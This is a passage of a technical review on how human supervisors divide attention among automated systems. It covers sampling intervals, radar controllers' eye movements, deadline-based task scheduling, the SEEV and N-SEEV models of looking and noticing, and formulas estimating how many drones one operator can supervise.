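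T = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose each vehicle develops a silent fault once every 100 hours and each look costs 2 units. If an unnoticed fault costs 1 unit per second, the supervisor should check each vehicle every 20 minutes, and the average fault will go unnoticed for 10 minutes. If an unnoticed fault costs 100 units per second, the best interval is 2 minutes and the average delay is 1 minute.

Moray and Inagaki's argument applies to such a supervisor. Even on the best schedule, the supervisor will leave some broken vehicles unattended for nearly 20 minutes in the first case, and an investigator who looks only at that delay could easily call it complacency. Ordering the supervisor to check more often would take time from the other vehicles. The fleet operator can reduce the delay without that loss by making each look quicker, for example with a display that shows every vehicle's condition at once,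 or by adding alerts.

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who easily caught automation failures when they had nothing else to do missed many of them when they were also busy with manual work. Whether or not the participants were complacent, a designer therefore cannot rely on a busy supervisor to catch silent automation failures, however well that person performs in a single-task test.

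The best interval depends on λ, which people have to estimate from experience, and this weakens the defence of the supervisor. A hundred hours without a fault may reassure a supervisor too much. If the true rate were one fault every 33 hours, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate the best interval in the first case would be under 12 minutes instead of 20.

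Experience is also biased, because supervisors do not learn from the faults they miss. In the study by Sibley and colleagues, trust in the automation fell among participants who detected its failures and rose among those who did not. If a supervisor notices only one fault in four and assumes there are no others, they will estimate λ at a quarter of its true value, double the interval between looks, and so miss even more faults. By Moray and Inagaki's standard this supervisor is complacent, because they look less often than is optimal, even though they followed all the evidence they had. Telling supervisors about the faults they missed would correct the estimate.

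## Radar controllers and tasks with deadlines

In Carbonell's and Sheridan's models, the person can correct the process, but a correction takes no extra time, whereas dealing with a broken vehicle may take minutes. In the late 1970s, researchers began to model people who watch moving objects and have to choose among tasks.

### What fighter controllers watched

A fighter controller uses a radar screen to direct a fighter by radio towards a target aircraft and to watch for other traffic. Each aircraft is a channel, but it moves about the screen, and its position matters mainly in relation to the other aircraft.

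Neville Moray studied these controllers with Richards and Low. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) includes a table of the controllers' eye movements. The researchers recorded which part of the display a controller was looking at each second, then calculated how likely the controller was to be looking at the same part or another part a second later. For example, a controller looking at the fighter had a 40 percent chance of still looking at it a second later and a 53 percent chance of looking at the target.

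If the next look depends only on the present one, these probabilities determine how a controller divides time in the long run:

| Part of the display | Share of time | Look duration (seconds) | Revisit interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 48% | 2.0 | 4 |
| Fighter | 34% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Rim of the screen | 6% | 1.1 | 19 |
| Console | 5% | 2.3 | 47 |
| Elsewhere | 3% | 1.3 | 47 |
| Tote board (written information) | 2% | 3.2 | 165 |
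| "Strangers" (other aircraft) | 2% | 1.4 | 78 |

Readings taken once a second miss quick glances, so the real looks were probably shorter and more frequent. The bottom two rows are especially rough. Their original probabilities are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that each row came from only about thirteen readings.

The tote board shows how a hard-to-read channel can delay looks at the others. Moray attributed the long looks at the board to its poor legibility and the amount of information it held. In nearly a quarter of cases, a controller who looked at the board was still reading it four seconds later, by which time they would normally have returned to the target.

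### Forgetting where the aircraft were

Moray, Richards and Brophy (1984), in *Visual Attention to Radar Displays*, describe a model of when a controller will look at an aircraft again. Growing uncertainty about the aircraft's position and the probability of a near collision both prompt another look. The uncertainty comes mainly from forgetting, which Carbonell had included as only one part of his divergence constant. Moray and colleagues treat forgetting as diffusion in two dimensions, like a drop of ink spreading in still water. In simple diffusion, uncertainty about the remembered position doubles when the time since the last look quadruples.

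Moray and Richards also measured forgetting directly, by testing how well people remembered the position of a simulated radar echo. On a screen 30 centimetres across, the standard deviation of the estimates started at 5 to 15 millimetres, depending on the controller's experience and the number of echoes, and grew with time. The forgetting became significant after roughly fifteen seconds. If the screen covered 120 nautical miles, the initial error would be two to six nautical miles.

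The controllers looked back at both the fighter and the target within about five seconds, so forgetting does not easily explain those looks. They were steering the fighter towards the target and probably needed to see whether it was turning as instructed. They left strangers unwatched for more than a minute at a time, long enough for their memory of them to fade badly. If uncertainty alone had determined where the controllers looked, they would have looked at strangers much more often. The second part of the model, the probability of a near collision, presumably has to account for much of the difference.

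Moray and colleagues used the model to predict when controllers would have too much information to handle, and compared it with eye movements recorded during simulated and live practice interceptions. They called this validation preliminary. The averages in the table of eye movements do not show what prompted each look, so they cannot establish whether the model is valid. The test of Carbonell's model had the same limitation.

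### Controllers also have jobs to do

Moray also reviewed research on civilian air traffic controllers, whose workload depends on talking to pilots as well as watching the screen. Krol found in 1971 that controllers considered an aircraft less of a burden when they were controlling it than when they were only tracking it, probably because a controller who has just given an instruction can predict the aircraft's position for many seconds.

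Controllers also need time to give instructions. Philipp, Reiche and Kirchner found that the difficulty of the work depended more on the gap between messages than on how much information they contained. Sperandio put the absolute limit at seven aircraft per controller. As traffic grew, controllers kept track of fewer details about each aircraft. When that was not enough, they called in a colleague, refused further aircraft or made pilots follow a rigid pattern, choices that a model of eye movements does not represent.

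### Blocks moving towards a deadline

Kamil Tulga, a doctoral student of Sheridan's at MIT, built an experiment on how people choose between tasks. In *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, Sheridan and Tulga describe a screen on which rectangular blocks, each representing a task, move at a steady speed towards a line that marks the deadline. A block's height shows the value of the work, its width shows how much work remains, and its distance from the line shows how much time is left.

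The participant shrinks a block by holding a cursor level with it, and can work on only one block at a time. A block that touches the line disappears. The aim is to remove as much block area as possible, so a tall block earns points faster than a low one.

In the basic version, blocks appeared at random in three rows, on average every 20 seconds in each row. A block took 5 seconds to remove. Three rows therefore produced about 15 seconds of work every 20 seconds, which would keep the participant busy 75 percent of the time. Three people each worked for 400 seconds under this condition and under six others, each of which changed one setting:

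| Condition | Share of available value earned |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 93% |
| Blocks move 2.5 times as fast | 89% |
| Blocks move at varying speeds | 92% |
| Blocks arrive a third more often | 80% |
| Values vary over twice the range | 93% |
| Partial credit for unfinished blocks | 94% |
| Blocks take twice as long to remove | 65% |

Shortening the deadlines made surprisingly little difference as long as participants had time to spare. The two large losses occurred when tasks arrived a third more often, which raised the average work to 100 percent of a participant's time, and when the service time doubled, which raised it to 150 percent. At 150 percent, even someone who never pauses can finish only about two thirds of the work.

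More frequent arrivals still raised the total earned, from about 92 points to 98. The participants did slightly more work but left much more undone, so output alone would have shown an improvement.

### Most valuable or most urgent

Suppose a drone supervisor has three tasks waiting:

| Task | Value | Time needed (seconds) | Deadline (seconds from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute a drone around a storm | 10 | 20 | 60 |
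| Stop a drone short of closed airspace | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Confirm a landing site | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A supervisor who starts with the most valuable task finishes rerouting after 20 seconds. By then the drone has entered closed airspace, and confirming the landing site would take until 35 seconds, which is too late. The supervisor gains 10 points and loses 11. A supervisor who takes the tasks in order of urgency finishes them after 10, 25 and 45 seconds, all on time, and gains 21 points.

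If a known set of waiting tasks can all be finished on time, doing them in order of deadline will finish them on time. The rule can fail when there is too much work to finish on time. If the storm is only 40 seconds away, the supervisor who follows deadlines finishes rerouting 5 seconds late and loses 10 points, almost as many as the 11 still lost by the supervisor who puts value first. The best plan is to stop the first drone, reroute the second and give up on the landing site, which loses only 5.

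Sheridan and Tulga used dynamic programming to find such plans in the experiment. This method finds the best sequence of decisions by combining the best solutions to smaller parts of the problem. Their program calculated the best order for all the blocks on the screen and began the first task. When a new block appeared, it recalculated the order.

This gives a perfect plan if every block is visible from the start, but not if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a task worth 1 point needs 10 seconds and is due in 10 seconds, while another worth 10 points needs 20 seconds and is due in 30. The program does the small task first, since that order leaves time for both. Five seconds later a third task appears, also worth 10 points, which needs 20 seconds and is due 42 seconds after the start. The program can now finish only one of the large tasks and ends with 11 points. If it had skipped the small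 task and started with the large one, it could have finished both large tasks and earned 20.

The researchers therefore added a *discount*, which reduced the weight of later steps in the plan. With a heavy discount, the program considered only the next task. In some of the runs with continual arrivals, the program earned a little more with a slight discount than with none. Sheridan and Tulga concluded that people should mostly do the most important thing first when they have too much to do and new tasks keep appearing, and should plan ahead when they have time to see what is coming and expect few surprises.

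A planner who can estimate which tasks will arrive has less need for a discount. *Modeling human decision making behavior in supervisory control* describes a version of the program with a Bayesian estimator, which predicts the tasks likely to appear soon and includes them in the calculation.

### How people compared with the program

The participants earned almost as much as the program. The program did slightly better than they did when there was little or no discount, and slightly worse when the discount was heavy. Its choices were most like theirs at a moderate discount, where it finished about as many tasks as they did and more of the same ones than at other settings. At those other settings it finished more tasks without earning more, because it spent time on unimportant blocks.

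People appeared to look less far ahead than a perfect planner would, which is sensible when the future is uncertain. But the comparison is based on only five runs by three people, and the researchers chose the discount to fit the data. Their program also had an urgency setting that gave extra weight to blocks near the deadline, but it did little to explain what people did.

Tulga's thesis, as Moray summarises it, suggests that strategy changes with load. When tasks came slowly, people simply chose a task rather than scheduling, because they had time for each in turn and found scheduling harder work. As the load rose, they neglected rows with time to spare, concentrated on busy ones and took less account of upcoming tasks. Urgency may therefore have mattered mainly at high loads.

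### Overloaded people reported less workload

Tulga also asked participants how heavy the workload felt. Sheridan (1983) reports in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* that the ratings rose with the load as long as people could keep up, then fell when the load increased further. Moray reports the same result and adds that performance fell too. Both accounts describe Tulga's experiments, so they confirm what he found but are not a replication.

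The two explanations differ slightly. Sheridan thought that participants cared less and less as their performance got worse, while Moray thought that they had lowered their standard of accuracy. People who no longer care may stop working hard, but people who have lowered their standard may still work hard to meet it. A workload rating cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another of Sheridan's students, Daryanian, examined what affects how much workload people feel in such a task. He combined three arrival rates, three block speeds and three service rates, and had three people compare all 27 combinations in pairs. They worked for 100 seconds on each combination before saying which had the higher workload. Felt workload correlated strongly with the time between arrivals, but not with block speed or service rate. Sheridan suggested that people changed their strategy radically when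 tasks arrived faster, but not when the other settings changed.

Yet in the earlier experiment, slower service had reduced the share of value earned more than anything else. People may therefore fall badly behind because each job takes longer, without feeling that their workload has increased much. Daryanian's participants also had the most trouble deciding which condition was harder when tasks came quickly. These findings make a supervisor's own report a doubtful warning of overload, although both come from small laboratory studies that used abstract blocks instead of realistic tasks.

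### Adding the person's limits to the schedule

Pattipati, Kleinman and Ephrath (1983), in *A dynamic decision model of human task selection performance*, developed a fuller account of how people choose among tasks that differ in value, time needed and deadline. Their model combines control theory, estimation theory (inferring the state of something from imperfect observations) and semi-Markov decision theory (choosing among actions that take varying amounts of time when the outcome is uncertain). People choosing tasks face this last kind of decision because a ten-second job commits them for longer than a two-second one, and the situation may change meanwhile. The model is normative, meaning it starts from what a person ought to do, but it is intended to predict what people actually choose, and the researchers fitted it to data from their own experiments.

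Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings applied scheduling to drone operators in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling* in 2010. Several drones circle over separate targets, and one operator searches their images one at a time. Each target has a reward, a search time and a time at which its images become available. The search time includes time lost switching between drones. The mission ends at a fixed time, and the operator cannot break off a search.

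The researchers give an example with five targets, all available within the first 28 time units. The expected reward is the reward multiplied by the chance that the operator will find the target:

| Target | Reward | Search time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 52 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 78 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 96 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 118 | 0.8 |

In a mission of 245 units, an operator who never failed should search for targets 3 and 5, which are worth 14.3 points together. (The researchers give targets 3, 1 and 2 as the best choice, but these are worth only 12.4.) A fallible operator does better with targets 1, 2 and 3, which have an expected reward of 5.0, compared with 3.2 for targets 3 and 5. Target 5 is the most valuable, but it is no longer worth the time because the operator has only about an 11 percent chance of finding it.

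That chance comes from earlier experiments with simulated drones, in which longer searches succeeded less often. It is hard to tell from such data whether searching for longer makes people less accurate or whether difficult images take longer to search. If difficult images explain the pattern, an operator might benefit from searching an easy image for longer, and the schedule should depend on how hard each image is. Bertuccelli and colleagues planned an experiment with human operators to test whether their schedules would help.

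### Tasks that nobody has announced

Scheduling models can represent work that takes minutes, deadlines and the time lost in switching tasks, none of which the earlier sampling models handled well. But they leave out how uncertainty about a channel grows while no one is watching it. Every block on Tulga's screen always showed its value, remaining work and deadline, so participants never had to look for a task or remember one.

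Suppose that problems arise at random moments on a drone, and that each takes 20 seconds to fix and must be fixed within a minute. If the display announces every problem, a supervisor with nothing else to do will fix them all. If the supervisor has to find problems by checking the drone once a minute, each may wait up to 60 seconds before the supervisor sees it. Any that waits more than 40 seconds cannot be fixed in time, so the supervisor loses a third of them even without ever choosing the wrong task.

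## The SEEV model: salience, effort, expectancy and value

A supervisor who has to find problems unaided must choose where to look before knowing what is there. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have been developing a model of this choice since 2001, called SEEV after the four influences it includes: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Researchers use it mainly to predict how pilots, drivers and other operators divide their looking time among the areas of a workspace.

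### Four influences on the next look

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the chance of looking at an area as

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and its surroundings. The small letters are weights that set how strongly each influence acts on the operator.

*Salience* (S) is how strongly something catches the eye, as a flashing warning does. *Effort* (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area, and it is the only term that makes a look less likely. *Expectancy* (EX) is how likely the observer thinks the area is to show something new, and *value* (V) is how much noticing it matters.

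Expectancy comes from Senders's work, and modellers estimate it from an area's bandwidth or from how often events happen there. As in the 1969 test on pilots, predictable changes do not count towards bandwidth, so an altimeter whose reading falls at a constant rate during a descent has a bandwidth of zero.

Value corresponds to Carbonell's costs, but SEEV derives it from the operator's tasks. Each task has a priority, and each area has some relevance to each task. An area's value is the sum of priority times relevance over all the tasks. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a priority of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has a priority of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, with a relevance of 0.4, so its value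 is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

If the weights on salience and effort are zero, only expectancy and value remain. Researchers call this the expected-value (EV) version and treat it as optimal, because an operator who follows it looks only where important information is likely to appear. The full version is descriptive, so it allows for an operator who glances at something because it is bright or neglects a screen because it is far to one side. Calling the EV version "optimal" is slightly generous, though, because Sheridan's analysis attaches a penalty to every look, and an ideal supervisor would look less often at a screen that takes longer to reach.

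### Three areas of a drone console

Suppose that an operator is using one drone to search for a missing person. The console has a camera feed, a map and a panel showing the aircraft's health. Searching has a priority of 0.6 and keeping the drone safe has 0.4. An expert rates relevance and expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, which become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. With equal weights, the EV version gives these shares of looking time, each area's sum being divided by the total:

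| Area | Relevance to search | Relevance to safety | Value | Expectancy | Value + expectancy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | High | Low | 0.73 | High | 1.73 | 48% |
| Map | Low | Moderate | 0.47 | Moderate | 1.13 | 31% |
| Health panel | None | High | 0.40 | Low | 0.73 | 20% |

Effort depends on where the eyes are now. If the operator is looking at the camera feed, the map might be 9 degrees away and the health panel, on a second screen, 45 degrees away. Dividing by 90 degrees gives efforts of 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting these efforts lowers the chance that the next look goes to the health panel from 20 percent to 8 percent. If the panel then flashes an alert with a salience of 4, the chance rises to 60 percent.

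These figures also depend on how the model combines the expert's ratings. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. With the same ratings and no effort term, multiplying would raise the camera feed's share to 62 percent and cut the health panel's to 11 percent.

### SEEV inside a NASA simulation

The rating scale in the example comes from the Man-machine Integration Design and Analysis System (MIDAS), a program NASA uses to estimate how people would cope with equipment or procedures that do not exist yet. MIDAS simulates a person's body, perception, memory and decision-making in a virtual workspace such as a cockpit.

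Before SEEV, an analyst had to enter the probability of each look by hand. For a simulation of two airline pilots, an experienced commercial pilot helped set these probabilities for ten areas and eight phases of flight. The simulated captain, for instance, had a 90 percent chance of looking through the left-front window during the landing. An analyst can use such a table to reproduce a known scan pattern, but not to predict how the pattern will change if a designer moves a display or an alarm goes off.

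MIDAS calculates SEEV's effort term itself, because it has the position of every display. It divides the angle between the current point of gaze and the display by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. The analyst rates expectancy, the importance of each task and the relevance of each area. Salience is a property of events, not displays, and ranges from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Since the other three terms never exceed 1, a flashing event usually draws the simulated operator's gaze, and it keeps its salience until the operator has looked at it and detected it.

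In MIDAS, objects inside the workstation pass from undetected to detected to comprehended, depending on how visible they are and how long the gaze rests on them, so looking at an object does not guarantee detecting it.

Gore and colleagues considered SEEV less prone to analysts' errors than the old tables because the analyst does not have to adjust every probability when the task or surroundings change. But the analyst must still rate expectancy and relevance for each situation, so the predictions still depend on the analyst's judgement.

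### Predicted and observed looking

The best early evidence for the model comes from Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003), in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*. Twelve instrument-rated pilots flew a high-fidelity simulator while watching for other aircraft outside and reading back messages from air traffic control. They received information about traffic and the flight by voice, on a display or both. The expected-value model accounted for 94 percent of the variance in where the pilots looked (a correlation of about 0.97), and for 90 percent in a second experiment. The researchers had derived the model from an earlier experiment, so they had less room than Carbonell's colleagues to adjust it to the new results.

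The fit was somewhat looser in a simulated Boeing 747 with a highly automated cockpit. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed looking.

Researchers outside Wickens's group have tested the model in an operating theatre. In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) had 61 anaesthetists anaesthetise a simulated patient while wearing eye trackers. Three experts set the expectancy and value ratings. The researchers divided the procedure into five phases and the surroundings into four groups of areas, such as the patient and the monitoring equipment. Across the twenty combinations, predicted and observed looking time correlated at 0.78. The model fitted senior anaesthetists, with almost nine years' experience on average, no better than juniors with little more than one.

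In the last phase, when the anaesthetists inserted a breathing tube, the correlation was even higher, at 0.82, but with only four points it was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The participants spent about 92 percent of this phase looking at the patient, so almost any model that puts the patient first will produce a high correlation. A model that gave the patient 40 percent and every other group 20 percent would have a correlation above 0.99 with the observed shares, although it would underestimate the patient's share by more than 50 percentage points. Correlations measure whether the pattern is right, but a designer who wants to know how long a display will go unwatched needs the actual percentages.

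A good fit also does not show why people looked where they did. Eisma and colleagues ran an experiment in which they hid all but one of the dials, and the results suggest that some of what modellers attribute to expectancy is really salience. However, professional pilots have had far longer to form expectations than the students in that experiment. The results also supported the effort term, because looks followed bandwidth more closely when the fast dials were in the middle, whether or not the other dials were hidden.

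### From looking to noticing

Wickens and several colleagues extended the model to N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) to predict missed events. According to *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009), the extended model predicts how people divide their looks among channels, how likely the eyes are to move between any two channels, and how many eye movements it takes to reach a new event.

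The simulated eyes first scan the workspace according to SEEV, making two fixations a second. An event then appears somewhere, with its own salience, expectancy and value. If the eyes do not reach it within 7.5 seconds, or fifteen fixations, the model counts it as missed. The distance between the eyes and the event when it begins varies by chance, so researchers repeat the simulation many times and count the misses.

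A simplified calculation shows how shares of looking turn into miss rates. If every fixation has the same chance *p* of landing on the right area, the chance of missing the event is

(1 − p)¹⁵

With the 8 percent chance from the drone console, the operator would miss 29 percent of events on the health panel, compared with 4 percent if the chance were 20 percent. Moving the panel closer to the camera feed could therefore prevent most misses.

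The researchers chose two fixations a second and 7.5 seconds by trying different settings until the model matched an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter, in which people had to notice changes in small autopilot mode indicators. The final correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95, but the researchers had tuned the model to these data.

### How often pilots missed the unexpected

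A harder test used events that pilots had little or no reason to expect. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies that included such events, for example another aircraft moving onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32 percent of them on average. The researchers separated the first unexpected event in an experiment, which was a complete surprise, from later ones, when the pilot had already seen something go wrong.

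| Event | Missed |
|---|---|
| Outside the window, complete surprise | 50% |
| Outside the window, after an earlier event | 23% |
| In the cockpit, complete surprise | 41% |
| In the cockpit, after an earlier event | 41% |
| Outside, complete surprise, with a highway-in-the-sky display | 55% |
| Outside, complete surprise, without that display | 33% |

A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow. It guides the aircraft well but keeps the pilot looking inside the cockpit.

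The researchers then used N-SEEV to simulate three comparisons: events outside versus events in the cockpit, when neither was a complete surprise; completely surprising events outside versus later ones; and flying with the highway display versus without it. To represent complete surprise, they lowered the event's expectancy from 0.2 to 0. To represent the highway display, they raised the expectancy and value of the main attitude instrument to 1. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73 across the six conditions. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7.

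The model predicted the effect of the highway display well but underestimated the effects of location and complete surprise. From the slopes that Wickens and colleagues report, it predicted that the highway display would add about 23 points to the miss rate, and the observed difference was 22. For location it predicted about 11 points against an observed 18, and for complete surprise about 10 against 27. The researchers suggested that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because until then the pilot has not realised that anything could go wrong. Also, more of the studies with complete surprises used a highway display, which would have exaggerated the observed effect of surprise.

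With only six points, treated as independent, a correlation of 0.73 or stronger in either direction would occur about one time in ten even if the model had no predictive power. The test was also not fully independent of the model's settings. The researchers acknowledged that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted the autopilot experiment and gave the best correlation with these pooled miss rates.

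Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) also anticipated the complaint that they had chosen their comparisons selectively. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, a conference paper on the same work, they replied that they had chosen conditions with plenty of data and large differences because these test a model harder than conditions without differences. That is a fair defence of the comparisons they ran, but it does not show how the model would do on the others. The conference paper also reverses the location effect given in the journal article, reporting that pilots missed 55 percent of events outside and 19 percent in the cockpit. Yet its conclusion says that pilots notice rare events better in the forward view. The journal article's figures agree with that conclusion, so they are safer to use.

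### Looking without noticing

N-SEEV in effect treats an event as noticed once the eyes reach it. But people sometimes fail to notice what they look at, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. The pooled miss rates combine events that pilots never looked at with events that they looked at but did not notice.

One comparison from the same studies suggests that the second kind matters. A head-up display projects flight data onto the pilot's forward view, so the pilot can read it without looking down. Pilots missed 36 percent of outside events with a head-up display and 27 percent without one, although eyes already pointing outside should reach an outside event sooner. Some of the flights without a head-up display used a highway display, which increases misses, so the true difference may be larger. Wickens and colleagues left this comparison out of the test of N-SEEV and selected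 three that the model could represent well.

The effect on a supervisor could be large. If each fixation has a 20 percent chance of landing on the right area, but the operator notices the event only half the time when looking there, the chance of noticing it per fixation is 10 percent. The miss rate after fifteen fixations then rises from 4 percent to 21 percent. Putting aircraft data on top of a drone's video feed might cause this kind of problem, because it reduces the effort of looking but adds things that compete for attention in the same place.

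In the anaesthesia study, by contrast, most misses probably happened because people did not look. While inserting the tube, participants looked at the monitoring equipment less than 1 percent of the time, and only 13 of 61 noticed that the patient's heart rate had dropped from 74 to 51. Participants whose looking was closer to the model's predictions were slightly more aware of the patient's condition (correlation 0.26). Time spent looking at the monitoring equipment had the same correlation with awareness, so the model added little to that simpler measure as a predictor of awareness.

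Making an alert brighter helps only up to a point. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens note that official guidance on warnings emphasises salience, but that the operator's tasks and the rest of the display also affect whether an alert gets noticed. For example, a flashing light stands out less on a panel where several others are flashing.

### Choosing the numbers

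Experts usually supply the ratings, and modellers choose the weights and how to combine the terms. *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* criticises SEEV and its successors because their results have varied widely with the factors and methods of calculation. On the drone console, for example, the health panel always came last, but its predicted share was 20, 11 or 8 percent, depending on whether the calculation added the terms, multiplied them or included effort from the camera feed.

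Wickens and colleagues argue that such models can identify poor designs quickly and cheaply, before anyone pays for a simulator study, but do not claim that they can find the best design. For example, N-SEEV predicted that pilots who had to watch a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft would miss 52 percent of surprising outside events (62 percent in the conference paper), and 83 percent if they were also dealing with an engine failure. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, similarly recommend these models for narrowing down the layouts a designer needs to consider. A correct ranking may be enough for this purpose.

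### Timing and differences between people

SEEV predicts the share of time spent looking at each area. As with the drivers' looks away from the road, these shares are a poor guide to how long each gap between looks lasts. SEEV's expectancy rating is also fixed, so it does not rise while an area goes unwatched, as the risk in Carbonell's model does. N-SEEV does produce a sequence of looks, but the modeller sets their pace.

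Recent work on driving adds the missing account of timing. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) simulates a driver who also has to search a screen. One part of the model steers and continually estimates how well the drive will go, while another, the supervisor, decides which task the driver looks at. In one demonstration, the simulated driver watched the road for about two seconds and then looked away for about as long. The estimate fell while the driver looked away and recovered after the driver looked back. The supervisor uses such changes to decide when to switch tasks, much as Sheridan's supervisor looks again when the last reading has lost enough of its value. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that drivers use it.

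Researchers also cannot tell from eye movements alone which of the four influences caused a look. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) asked the operators themselves. Participants watched two robots on six video feeds, three for each robot, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards they replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained why they had switched views. A language model then annotated more shifts in the same way and wrote a profile for each participant to check.

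Some patterns were common to many participants, but others varied between people and between scenarios. The explanations may be partly wrong, since people forget why they looked somewhere. Zhou and colleagues used only shifts from the last five minutes of viewing, partly to limit this problem. If the differences are real, one set of SEEV weights describes an average operator, and a layout that suits this average may lead a particular supervisor to neglect one of the robots.

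## How attention entered estimates of vehicle capacity

SEEV predicts how an operator will divide looks among the vehicles on a console, but not how many vehicles the console should have. In simulator studies, one person had controlled from one to twelve aircraft, depending largely on how much the aircraft could do on their own. Engineers wanted a formula to estimate how many vehicles one person could control in a system that had not yet been built.

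### The simple estimate

In 2003 and 2004, Olsen, Goodrich and Wood proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of ground robots one operator can handle. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The fan-out is NT/IT + 1. If a delivery drone flies for ten minutes without help and then needs one minute of service, one operator can handle eleven drones, because the other ten can each have a minute of service while the first is flying.

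The formula leaves out the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. Suppose a drone's landing site is blocked, and the drone hovers for two minutes before its operator, who is looking at another screen, notices. Those two minutes are neither neglect time, since the drone is no longer doing its job, nor interaction time, since nobody is helping it. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the simple estimate holds only if no queue forms and the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help and always turns to the right vehicle.

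An operator with eleven of these drones would also have no time to spare. Earlier research suggests that performance gets significantly worse when people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Limiting the operator to that level lowers the estimate for the delivery drones from eleven to seven, even if the operator notices every problem immediately.

### Adding the waits

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divided the time a vehicle spends waiting into three parts. Mary Cummings led the MIT laboratory that produced all the vehicle studies in this section.

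- The *interaction wait* is the time a vehicle spends in trouble while the operator works out what is wrong and sends new instructions.
- The *queue wait* (WTQ) is the time it waits because the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- The *wait due to loss of situation awareness* (WTSA) is the time it waits because the operator does not realise that it needs help. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

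The interaction wait is already part of IT, so the revised estimate adds only the other two:

FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

Both waits are totals over all their occurrences, so they must cover the same period as NT and IT. In the example below, that period is one cycle of flight and service.

Suppose that each time a delivery drone needs help, it waits 20 seconds in the queue and 70 seconds unnoticed. The estimate is then 600 / (60 + 20 + 70) + 1, or five drones instead of eleven. The waits also change which improvements are worth making. The table assumes that each improvement leaves the other times unchanged.

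| Change to the system | Simple estimate | Estimate with waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 5 |
| Service takes 30 seconds instead of 60 | 21 | 6 |
| Drones wait 10 seconds unnoticed instead of 70 | 11 | 7.7 |

Under the simple estimate, faster controls nearly double the number of drones one operator can supervise, so a designer using it would work on the controls. When the estimate includes the time drones spend waiting for the operator, faster controls add only one drone, while an alert that helps the operator notice problems sooner adds more than two.

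### Four simulated drones

To find out how long the waits are, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated a real drone. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators watched their progress, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire.

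The researchers gave each operator one of four schedule displays, so only three people used each:

- a table of times and targets
- a colour-coded timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen. The researchers measured the waits from mouse clicks and the simulator's records.

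| Wait | What the researchers counted | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Queue | Time a drone waited when the operator turned to it straight after finishing with another | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Lost awareness | Time a drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 | 239.7 |

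Loss of awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it.

People using the display that highlighted busy periods kept trying to perfect the schedule in their spare moments, and they lost track of what the drones were doing. In the harder session, their drones waited unnoticed significantly longer than the drones of people with automatic firing. Only three people used each display, so the evidence is weak, but advice about future workload could plausibly draw attention away from present problems.

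When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the equation, the capacity estimates fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. Even with automatic firing, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

### What the revised estimate can support

The estimates were bound to fall, because adding any wait to the denominator lowers the result. The experiment showed how far they fell, but not whether the new estimates were right, since every operator had four drones. A direct test would vary the number of drones to find where performance begins to suffer.

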